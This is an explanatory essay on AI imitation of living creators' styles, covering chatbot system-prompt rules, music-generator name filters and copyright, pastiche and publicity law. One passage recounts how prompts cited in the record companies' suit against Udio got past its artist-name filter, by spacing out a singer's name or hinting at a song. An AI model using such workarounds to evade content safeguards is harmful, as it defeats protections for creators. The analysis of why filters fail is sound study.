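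Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, tried the same request and got the same axolotl, in a drawing Willison called "not very good". Because the prompt already contained both the request and the answer, this is only weak evidence that the rule works. A better test would use a character that the prompt doesn't mention.

The prompt is much less strict about style. In another example, a user wants the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* drawn as closely as possible. Claude declines because the cover art is Eric Carle's and the caterpillar is a protected character. It offers instead an original cover "in a similar spirit", with bold, hand-painted colours and simple, friendly shapes, which are features of Carle's style.

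Carle died in 2021, so the example doesn't show what Claude would do for a living illustrator. Still, the prompt has no separate rule for living artists, and it would be odd for Claude to offer a style unasked and then refuse when somebody requested it. The new cover must have none of the original's "signature features", which may be hard to judge because a model could easily confuse what is distinctive about one cover with the general look of Carle's work.

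The prompt also treats writing and drawing differently. Claude is "happy to write creative content involving fictional characters", so it would presumably write the parent a bedtime story about Sonic, though it would not draw him. The prompt has no rule on writing in an author's style. Claude does avoid writing about real, named public figures, and avoids persuasive text that attributes invented quotations to them. These rules would cover a made-up interview with a famous living novelist, but not a story that imitates the novelist's style without mentioning the novelist.

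### Where these instructions apply

Claude's instructions differ between versions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026, version of 9 November) does not ban reproducing lyrics or passages, or drawing characters. It tells Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". An ordinary pastiche would be hard to describe that way.

Opus 5 may still decline to recite a song on request. Both prompts mention an "ip_reminder", one of several messages that Anthropic may add to a conversation when a classifier or another condition triggers it. Neither prompt includes its wording, but "ip" presumably stands for intellectual property. Claude may also have learned some caution in training.

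Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, which outside developers use to build products on Claude. A company selling a novel-writing app built on the API would have to write its own instructions on imitating living authors or rely on Claude's default behavior.

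### Why is there no matching rule for prose?

The concern among creative people that led to OpenAI's image rule seems to apply to novelists too, so something else probably explains the difference.

Literary tradition may explain part of the difference. Writers learn by imitating authors they admire, parody is an established genre, and publishers hire living authors to continue a dead author's series. That may be why a ban on pastiche would seem strange, and many people would find it absurd if a chatbot refused to write a parody. But painters also learn by copying other painters, and art students still do it in galleries, so tradition doesn't explain why a ban on imitating painters seemed acceptable.

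A stronger explanation is that generated pictures can replace an artist's work more easily. Illustrators often sell single pictures to order, and an image generator produces one in seconds. A novelist sells a whole book, and a page in the novelist's style doesn't replace it. Models have also been poor at imitating less famous writers, as Gupta and Ishihara found with Amazon reviewers. But this explanation gets weaker as models get better at long texts, and it never worked well for copywriters, columnists and others who write short pieces to order. If substitution were the main concern, there should have been a rule for short prose from the start.

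Public pressure explains the timing of the image rule better. By the time OpenAI's refusal took effect in October 2023, Rutkowski's complaint was a year old and widely reported. Pictures also make the complaint easy to understand, because anyone can put two side by side and see the resemblance, whereas comparing two novelists takes hours of reading. Thousands of authors did sign an open letter in July 2023 from the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, which complained that AI mimicked their style as well as their language and stories. But the letter asked companies to get permission and pay for using their work, and a refusal to write pastiche would not have given authors either.

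The threat of lawsuits is most convincing as an explanation for the rules on lyrics and passages. Willison noted that the new section of the Fable prompt appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. A ban on reciting lyrics can't undo the training that the suit was about, but a chatbot that recites a publisher's songs would give the publisher useful evidence.

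Anthropic may have had a similar rule before the suit, so the timing may be weaker evidence than it looks. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, which works from an unofficial copy of the June 2026 prompt, describes a ban on lyrics, poems and full paragraphs, and a limit of under 15 words on quotations from any source. If that copy is accurate, the September change put a stricter version of an existing rule into the published prompt. Willison compared the published prompts, so his comparison could not show a rule that had existed only in an unpublished one.

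Legal risk seems to explain the rules on lyrics better than it explains OpenAI's image rule, which covers painters without lawyers but not Studio Ghibli. The image rule looks more like a response to public complaints. Both pressures are weaker for pastiches of living novelists, which have caused less public anger than imitation paintings and would be harder for a publisher to sue over than copied text.

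There is probably a practical reason as well. People nearly always include an artist's name in an image prompt to affect the picture, but they give a chatbot authors' names for many reasons, such as checking a quotation, planning an essay or choosing a birthday present. A blocklist of living novelists would interfere with all of these. Such mistakes happen even with pictures, as Firefly's confusion of typefaces with artists shows. A chat model could consider the meaning of the request instead, but it would then have to decide how much imitation is too much. For example, someone who asks for shorter sentences, "a bit like Sally Rooney", may only want an edit.

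### Why filtering a name does not filter a sound

Music involves both kinds of rule. The Fable prompt bars Claude from reciting a living songwriter's lyrics or writing out the melody, but it has no rule against new lyrics in the songwriter's style. A music generator, by contrast, produces a finished recording, usually with a voice.

Suno and Udio restricted artists' names early on. By 2024, Suno was rejecting prompts that named an artist, while Udio replaced the name with descriptive tags. Udio's method changes little if the tags describe the artist well, because the model still receives a request for much the same music.

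The major record companies sued both services in June 2024, and their complaint against Udio gave examples of prompts that got past the service's filter. One spelled out Mariah Carey's name with spaces between the letters and added a few facts about her. The companies alleged that the result resembled "All I Want for Christmas Is You". Another prompt contained "my tempting 1964 girl" and "hitsville", which hint at the Temptations' song "My Girl" and the headquarters of their label, Motown. The companies chose these examples to help win a lawsuit, so they don't show how many users got round the filter.

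A better filter would easily catch a name with spaces in it. Blocking a singer's sound is harder because the filter only checks words, while the sound comes from the trained model. The model learned to connect the singer's recordings with many words, including words for genres, decades, moods and vocal techniques, and removing the name leaves those other connections in place. This is why Nagarajan and Dong could get close to Billie Eilish's sound without her name, and why Udio sometimes produced vocals like Justin Vernon's. Someone who uploads a recording for the system to follow may not need to describe the sound at all.

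To filter the sound itself, a service has to examine the finished audio. *Audio fingerprinting* reduces a recording to a compact code and looks for the same code in a database. It is good at catching copies of existing recordings, but will usually miss a new song in a similar voice. A service can also compare voices directly, but it then needs a similarity cut-off and samples from every singer it wants to protect. Some people sound alike, so a strict cut-off would also block unknown singers who resemble a star. Style is even harder to filter, because many records besides Eilish's have a breathy voice over deep bass.

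Agreements with record companies have started to change how music generators handle requests. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Universal and Udio announced a new service for 2026, trained on licensed music. In the meantime, Udio stopped users from downloading their songs and promised fingerprinting and filtering. Suno planned to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026. Warner said its artists and songwriters would choose whether new AI music could use their names, voices and compositions.

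Under this kind of agreement, users could pay to name an artist instead of having a filter block the request. Limiting downloads also offers a protection that a name filter cannot, because imitations that stay inside Udio don't compete with the artist's own songs on streaming services. But an independent singer has no label to negotiate such terms. For that singer, the change in training data may matter more than any filter, since a model that wasn't trained on someone's recordings has much less to imitate them with. It could still produce a similar voice by combining others from its training data.

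## Does copyright protect a creator's style?

Copyright lets the maker of a work stop other people from copying it, but generally doesn't cover the maker's style. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even when a protected work explains or illustrates it. Style isn't on the list, but courts have mostly treated a way of painting or writing as an idea or a method. ChatGPT's statement to Futurism that Studio Ghibli's art style "is copyrighted" was wrong, at least under US law.

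A federal court in Illinois explained the rule with an example in *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972). Picasso could hold the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could paint three women in a Cubist manner, provided they did not substantially copy Picasso's picture. If copyright protected style, the first Cubist could have charged every later one for permission, and under current law the artist's heirs could usually have kept charging until 70 years after the artist's death.

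It is harder to say where an idea ends and its expression begins. Judge Learned Hand described the problem in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Someone can describe a play in more and more general terms until little remains except the theme. At some point the description no longer contains anything the playwright owns, but Hand thought nobody could ever fix that point. With a painting, "a moody fantasy landscape with thick brushwork" describes a style, while "a rider in a red cloak, on the left, facing a burning tower across a frozen lake" comes close to describing one particular picture.

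Mahajan, in *'Create an Image in ____ Style'*, questions whether anyone can separate style from expression, and quotes Susan Sontag's remark that there are "no style-less works of art". The two do seem inseparable in any single picture, where each brushstroke belongs to both. But a court has to decide whether a second picture took too much from the first, and that doesn't require separating style from expression.

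### What Columbia took from Saul Steinberg

*Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) shows how a court makes that decision. In 1976 Saul Steinberg drew a cover for *The New Yorker* that looks west from Ninth Avenue in Manhattan. A few city blocks appear in detail, and everything beyond the Hudson River shrinks to a patch of America, the Pacific and some distant countries. Columbia's poster for the 1984 film *Moscow on the Hudson* looks east instead, across Manhattan and the Atlantic to Moscow, with the film's main characters in front. Columbia's art director admitted using Steinberg's picture as a reference.

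Judge Louis Stanton accepted that Columbia was free to draw the world as a self-absorbed New Yorker might see it, because that was an idea. He then compared the details of the two pictures. Both look straight down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues before reaching a river. Both show about four blocks in detail and become sparser with distance. Both have a narrow band of blue wash for the sky, a band of red along the horizon, and spiky, childlike lettering. Many of the buildings, cars and water towers are also very similar.

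Columbia argued that two drawings of New York would naturally resemble each other, but Steinberg had invented the buildings, so Columbia's artist could not have found them by looking at the city. Stanton also wrote that style is "one ingredient of 'expression'", so the shared sketchy, whimsical manner counted against Columbia. He found that the poster infringed Steinberg's copyright, and rejected the parody defence because the poster made no comment on Steinberg's picture.

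Style therefore mattered, but only together with a viewpoint, a composition and many details from one identifiable drawing. If Columbia had commissioned a Steinberg-like drawing of a diner in Ohio, the style alone would probably not have been enough for infringement. A single trial judge decided the case, so other courts don't have to follow the decision, but its method is common.

Image models can repeat Columbia's mistake without anybody intending it. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, requests for Van Gogh's style often reproduced the sky from *The Starry Night*. Van Gogh's paintings are free to copy, but if one picture dominated the training images of a living artist's work in the same way, a request for that artist's style could reproduce protected parts of the picture without the user recognising them. Ignorance would not be a defence in the United States. In 1976 a court held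 George Harrison liable for copying "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", although it accepted that he had done so subconsciously.

### Training, storage and output

AI imitation raises separate legal questions about copying works to train a model, about any works the finished model still contains, and about any output that is too close to one of them. A court can reach a different answer on each.

Training involves copying whole works, so in the United States a developer usually relies on *fair use*, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent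 library of pirated books was not. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle the case. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training.

The first US appeals court to consider fair use in AI training ruled against the developer. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that Ross had no right to use the legal publisher's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to build a competing research tool. Ross's tool did not reproduce the headnotes for its users, so training can infringe copyright even when the output doesn't. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasised that this was not a generative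 AI case. Ross also wanted to compete with the company whose material it used, whereas a general image model has a much less direct relationship with any one illustrator.

European courts have disagreed about whether models store copies of their training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used in its training, because the model did not store or reproduce them. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The cases involved different laws and evidence, and a model may memorise a famous song without memorising a typical photograph. Lee (2025) argues in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* that memorisation inside a model should not count as infringement unless a matching output appears.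 This would protect developers from liability for copies that never appear in an output, but creators would have to find a prompt that reproduces their work.

To decide whether a model's output infringes copyright, a US court asks whether it copied protected expression and is substantially similar to the original. Defendants can answer that they took only a style. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt argued that outputs copied only the photographic "look" of a photography company's car pictures. PayAuthors, a website that follows AI copyright cases, puts the number of photographs at about 104,000 in *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The argument is appealing where many images share the same lighting and angle, since nobody owns such conventions.

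Text can be just as hard to categorize. A lyric that borrows three lines from an existing song raises a different problem from a new lyric in the same singer's style. In a suit by music publishers against Anthropic, the judge suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing in October 2026, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in the case.

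Courts must also decide who is responsible for an infringing output. Midjourney has tried to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that a company can still be liable if it intentionally promotes infringement. Advertising a generator's ability to copy particular characters could therefore be riskier than failing to block such copying.

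### Can lawful imitations make the training unlawful?

Copyright may have its best chance of limiting imitation of style in disputes over whether developers can lawfully train models on copyrighted works. The relevant theory is *market dilution*, in which creators lose sales to large numbers of competing works that don't copy any particular work. A thousand generated pictures might each be lawful, but together they could reduce what an illustrator earns, and the model could make them only because its developer had copied illustrations.

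The US Copyright Office supported this theory in its pre-publication report on AI training, released in May 2025. The fourth factor of fair use refers to the "effect" on a work's market, and the Office saw no reason to count only the effect of infringing copies. For example, thousands of generated romance novels could reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training. The Office also thought imitating a creator's style could harm that creator's market even when no output was substantially similar to a particular work. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

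Judge Vince Chhabria developed the argument a month later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case thirteen authors brought over the training of Meta's Llama models. He thought no earlier use of copyrighted works had come close to having the same potential to flood a market, though he wrote that the harm would vary. Generated novels might barely affect Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Meta still won. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it. The case supports the theory but doesn't show that anyone's market was diluted.

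Alsup had rejected an argument about the same kind of harm in *Bartz* two days before. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works, not to protect authors from competition. Chhabria called this a poor analogy, since teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time.

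Chhabria is right that scale affects writers' incomes, but it is less clear that it affects their rights. Lee argues that non-infringing works should not count as market harm merely because they share a genre with works in the training data, and that the Office's theory is unconstitutional. The US Constitution allows copyright in order to promote progress, which Lee takes to include technological progress as well as new books and pictures. On this view, a court should distinguish general competition from a work that replaces a specific original.

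An older case also favours Lee. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. Its games competed with Sega's but did not contain Sega's protected expression, and the appeals court found the copying to be fair use. A court that accepted dilution would have to explain why the same reasoning fails when there are millions of competing works.

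Opponents of the theory reject it to different degrees. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) calls individual rights "a poor fit" for speculative collective harms but accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, describes a similar brief in which Authors Alliance, a group that favours wider access to authors' work, warns that a rule adopted for AI would not stay limited to AI. Another 55 outside individuals and groups filed or joined briefs.

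The conflict is sharper when a model imitates a named creator than in the romance-novel example. A buyer who wants "a Rutkowski" and generates one is directly connected to a particular artist's market, so the harm should be easier to prove. But the closer the theory comes to compensating Rutkowski for the loss of his style, the more it protects something that section 102(b) leaves free. Even if courts accept the dilution theory, it would count against the developer's copying during training and would not make each imitation an infringement. A plaintiff would also need economic evidence, which a later section covers, of the loss that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* failed to show.

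### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in San Francisco. Part of their complaint concerned pictures generated "in the style" of the artists, as Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* describes. They had a problem from the start because they conceded that no output was likely to closely match any specific training image.

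In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint. He doubted that the artists could treat every output as an infringing derivative of their work without showing substantial similarity. He also dismissed the copyright claims of McKernan and Ortiz, who had not registered their works as US law requires before most such suits, and limited Andersen's to the works she had registered. Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit* notes that he let the artists rewrite nearly all their other claims. The claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt failed for the time being, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023), but Andersen could keep suing Stability AI over the copying of her registered pictures for training.

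The artists returned with more plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and added Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They now argued that the model was an infringing copy because it contained their works in altered form, and that distributing the model amounted to distributing those works. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, reports that Orrick found both theories plausible in August 2024. He did not rule on whether a model contains pictures, because a judge largely accepts the plaintiffs' facts at this stage. In a passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian copyright lawyer, Orrick also wrote that whether Stability infringed directly or induced its users to infringe would depend on how Stable Diffusion works. The artists could point to a boast by Stability's chief executive about compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file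 that could recreate them.

The artists brought their claim about Midjourney's list of artists' names under trademark law rather than copyright. The Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, also forbids false suggestions of endorsement. David Holz had shared the list as examples of styles Midjourney could produce. The artists argued that the list, along with Midjourney's display of users' images, suggested to the public that they endorsed the product. Midjourney replied that the artists had not identified anything false, but Orrick left the likelihood of confusion for a later stage, as IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports.

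A second Lanham Act claim comes closer to protecting style itself. *Trade dress* is the distinctive look, such as the shape of a bottle, by which buyers recognise where a product comes from. The artists say that recurring elements of their work identify it in this way and that Midjourney imitates them. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in January, they ask whether Midjourney misappropriated their trade dress by "generating images imitating their distinctive artistic styles". Orrick also allowed this claim to continue in 2024, but the artists still have to prove that buyers treat the look of a picture as a sign of who made it. Viewers could easily recognise Rutkowski's style and still know that a Midjourney user made the image.

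The same filing shows how slowly the case is moving. The artists want to represent a class they believe numbers in the millions, while the companies say that questions specific to each member will outweigh the ones they share. Stability AI had handed over about 100 terabytes of training data, and the artists complained that it came without a guide to its contents. The artists had dropped their claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects copyright information attached to works.

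Orrick has not yet decided whether the companies infringed the artists' rights. On 28 September 2026, he moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to 29 September 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he doesn't expect to allow more delays, but there is no trial date. All four companies still face copyright claims, and Midjourney is the only one also facing Lanham Act claims.

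### The EU, the UK and Japan

European Union copyright law has an exception that allows copying for the purpose of *pastiche*. The Court of Justice defined this legal term on 14 April 2026 in *Pelham II*, a dispute that arose after the German producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of a Kraftwerk track in another song. According to *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), a pastiche must evoke one or more existing works and be noticeably different from them. It may use some of their characteristic protected elements, but only to enter into a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with those works. The dialogue can take the form of "an overt stylistic imitation", but concealed imitation and plagiarism don't qualify.

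IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) points out that imitations of style in Europe need the pastiche exception only when they use protected elements, and that the Court made no specific ruling on style. But the Court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had warned that style isn't always an unprotected idea, because someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may borrow elements that are original in combination. This is similar to the reasoning in *Steinberg*.

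The Court's definition of pastiche could allow many generated pictures. TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche* argues that it covers a good deal of what image models do, such as producing a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt. The Court also decided that no one has to prove the user intended a pastiche, as long as a person who knows the original would recognise it as one. *From Sampling to Generative AI*, a journal comment on the case, discusses why this matters for AI outputs. It helps defendants because a court can judge the picture without asking what the user or model intended. But many users ask for a living artist's look simply because they find it attractive. If the resulting picture takes protected elements without recognisably engaging with the artist's work, it doesn't seem to be much of a "dialogue" with that work.

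The UK has its own pastiche exception. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The pastiche exception in copyright law* (2026), the defence requires a genuine imitation of style or a true medley, and it fails when the copying is used to impersonate and deceive. A labelled homage is therefore safer than an image that passes for the artist's own work.

UK copyright law has an exception for data analysis in non-commercial research, which doesn't help a company training a commercial model. But the law applies to copying in the UK. Getty alleged that Stability had taken millions of its images, and Stability admitted using at least some. Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI* notes, however, that Stability denied training the model in the UK. Getty eventually dropped the training claim for lack of evidence. It also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The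 judge's ruling that the model was not an infringing copy therefore decided the copyright case, and Getty received permission to appeal.

Japan has the most detailed official guidance on training aimed at one creator. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act permits copying for purposes such as data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' 2024 *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* explains how the article applies to AI. The document is influential but doesn't bind the courts.

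The agency treats style as an idea, so training a model to produce a creator's style can fall within the exception. But it recognises that one person's works may share creative expression as well as a style. A developer who aims to reproduce that shared expression, for example by fine-tuning a model on a small set of the creator's works, can't rely on the exception. Someone who trains a model on a few of an illustrator's pictures, as someone did with Hollie Mengert's, would have to show whether they aimed to reproduce the illustrator's expression or only the style.

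The guidance also addresses market dilution, in which many works in the same style crowd a creator's market. An abstract fear of dilution is not enough to remove the exception, but the agency recorded a dissenting opinion that dilution might be enough where generated works actually replace demand for a specific creator. That scenario is narrower than the US Copyright Office's romance-novel example and better fits the complaint of an artist like Rutkowski.

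### What a model must do when someone asks for a living creator's style

Copyright law in these countries doesn't require a model to refuse a prompt just because it names a living creator. A new story in a novelist's manner, with its own plot, characters and sentences, will usually be lawful. The concern in Anthropic's constitution about helping people violate intellectual property rights therefore gives Claude little reason to refuse an ordinary pastiche.

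A company does have a legal reason to stop its model from reproducing protected parts of particular works. The risk is higher with living creators because nearly everything they have made is still in copyright, whereas Van Gogh's paintings are not. But a creator's name in a prompt is a poor guide to the risk. Uploading an illustrator's picture and asking for the same scene from the other side of the street is much closer to what Columbia did with its poster than typing the illustrator's name and asking for a penguin. Checking the finished picture against existing works would address this problem better than a list of names, although it would require access to the works and a sensible threshold for similarity.

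OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists therefore goes further than copyright requires. Copyright doesn't justify its exception for studio styles either, since the law protects an individual's style no more than a studio's. Companies may have good reasons for such rules, including the risk of claims over names and voices, which copyright doesn't settle. Developers that let users imitate named artists could also face greater legal risk if courts accept the market dilution argument or if the *Andersen* artists win on trade dress, even if none of the pictures copied an existing one.

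## Do laws on names, voices and identity protect what copyright does not?

Some laws protect creators themselves rather than their works. The main one in the United States is the *right of publicity*, which generally gives people control over the commercial use of their name, image, likeness and voice. It comes from state law, so its scope varies by state. The right belongs to the person even when someone else owns their work. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) points out that musicians often don't own the copyright in their recordings but do hold their publicity rights, so a record company's permission may not be enough.

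*False endorsement* is a claim under the Lanham Act, the trademark law that the *Andersen* artists also used against Midjourney. It applies when a use of someone's identity is likely to make people think that person approved or sponsored a product. The right of publicity doesn't depend on confusion, so an advertiser who prints a singer's photograph may violate her right even if a clear note says she has nothing to do with the product.

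Neither claim requires anyone to have copied a work, which is why both can cover imitations that copyright allows.

### Two singers who would not do commercials

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, a former backing singer of Midler's, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture. Copyright did not protect Midler, because US law lets anyone with rights to a song make a new recording that sounds just like an old one.

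In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue under California law over an imitation of her voice, even though copyright does not protect a voice. The court called a voice "as distinctive and personal as a face". It held that a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product has taken something that belongs to the singer. It did not hold that every imitation of a voice in an advertisement is unlawful. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

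Tom Waits had a stronger case on the facts. He refused on principle to appear in commercials and had said so publicly. In 1988 Frito-Lay's agency wrote a radio advertisement for Doritos that was inspired by his song "Step Right Up". It hired a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years and could reproduce his gravelly voice. The agency knew the risk and also recorded a version that sounded less like him, but Frito-Lay chose the closer imitation. A jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, most of it to punish the companies, and in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the same appeals court upheld nearly all of it. Waits also proved false endorsement, since listeners could easily have thought he had changed his mind about commercials.

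Both singers were famous and had recognisable voices, which the advertisers deliberately imitated to sell something. In Waits's case, the imitation had to be good enough for people who knew his voice to believe he was singing. Another singer's bluesy growl would not have been enough if it only reminded them of him.

Most of these facts are missing when a private user types a singer's name into a music generator and plays the result at home. The imitation is deliberate, but the user isn't selling anything. If the user then licenses the song to a snack company for a commercial, *Midler* applies much as it did in 1988, and it shouldn't matter that software produced the voice.

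It is less clear whether the company behind the generator would be liable. It sells subscriptions, and customers may be paying partly for songs that sound like famous people. But its role is closer to Hedwig's than to Ford's, and Midler won against an advertiser, not the singer it hired. A court would have to decide whether a company that produces imitations on request is using each singer's voice to sell its service.

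Companies still hire human imitators, too. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola over a football advertisement after an agency hired a Cash tribute singer for it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025), the estate alleges that the agency wanted the advertisement to sound as much like Cash as possible. The facts closely resemble those in *Midler*, except that Cash is dead and his estate is relying on a newer Tennessee law.

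In a New York case, two voice actors sued Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated speech, for offering imitations of their voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that the court dismissed the copyright claims over the generated voices because the generated clips were new recordings that mimicked the originals without reproducing them. But the court let the actors pursue claims under New York's publicity statute, which prohibits unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice. This was an early ruling, so the actors still had to prove their case. The ruling matters for lesser-known creators because neither actor was as famous as Midler or Waits.

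### Newer laws on digital replicas

The *Midler* rule protects well-known singers from advertisers. Legislators have since tried to protect more people, and to cover uses outside advertising.

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect in July 2024. D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* describes it as expressly prohibiting the commercial use of a person's cloned voice or likeness. The Act defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify with a particular individual, whether real or simulated, so judges no longer need to extend older law to cover soundalikes like the one in *Midler*. Companies can also be liable for supplying software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission.

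That condition probably excludes most general music generators. A program built to clone one country singer clearly meets it, but a service that produces millions of songs, a few of which sound like that singer, probably doesn't. The Act separately covers anyone who makes an individual's voice available to the public knowing that the individual did not authorise it, and this could be easier to prove against such a service.

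There is no comparable federal law, although Congress has been considering one. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, and it had moved to the full Senate by mid-July, according to Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that online platforms would have to remove unauthorised deepfakes unless the person portrayed had licensed them. The protection would not depend on fame. In Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor, says that those who deserve protection range from songwriters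 to students.

The bill would do little for an illustrator whose brushwork others imitate, because it covers only a person's appearance and voice. The US Copyright Office had already considered whether a new right should go further. Its July 2024 report on digital replicas recommended a federal law to protect everyone, not just celebrities, against people who knowingly distribute unauthorised replicas. Making a replica without distributing it would not create liability, so private users would again be safe.

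Many artists had asked the Office to include style in the new right. The Office took their concerns about competition from AI imitations seriously, but recommended leaving style out for now. It cited the copyright principle that others are free to use a style, and thought existing laws already gave artists some protection when an imitation copied a particular work or misled buyers. The report only advises Congress. It doesn't conflict with the Office's later support for the market dilution theory, because that theory concerns copying during training.

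Denmark's government took a different approach in 2025, proposing to add protection against digital imitations to the country's copyright law. Under the draft, people could object when someone shared a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or other personal characteristics without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. The draft made exceptions for parody, satire and pastiche, and was planned to take effect on 31 March 2026.

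A second part of the Danish draft covered realistic imitations of artistic performances. This comes closer to protecting a creator's manner, because a performance includes phrasing, movement and timing as well as the sound of a voice. But it wouldn't cover a new painting with Greg Rutkowski's light and colours, because the painting doesn't imitate a performance.

### What the musicians suing Suno want to protect

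The most ambitious attempt to use these laws against AI imitation is a lawsuit against Suno, filed on 31 August 2026 in a federal court in Massachusetts. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the musicians Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle allege that Suno's product uses musicians' names as a "retrieval key", so that entering a name produces a song, a written description and a picture that together evoke that musician. They invoke publicity laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico, and seek to represent other musicians as well. They make no copyright claim and don't argue that any output reproduces a recording.

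The musicians' lawyers tested Suno by entering the musicians' names. For Buddy Guy, a Chicago blues musician, they say it produced vocals that evoked his tone, register and phrasing, which resembles the claim in *Midler*. For Carly Simon, one result was a song that Suno described as "1970s soft rock singer-songwriter", a description that would fit dozens of other people. Calle is a saxophonist, and his name led to Latin jazz with pictures of a saxophone and palm trees. His claim can't depend on a singing voice, so the musicians argue that a recognisable way of playing or composing identifies a person as well as a voice does.

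Some older case law supports them. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig and an evening gown beside a board of letters. Viewers could easily tell that it represented Vanna White, who turned the letters on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The court that decided *Midler* let her sue even though the advertisement did not use her name, voice or face, because an advertiser can exploit someone's identity without them. By the same reasoning, a combination of accordion, fiddle and late-1980s rock could perhaps identify Lowery's band Camper Van Beethoven.

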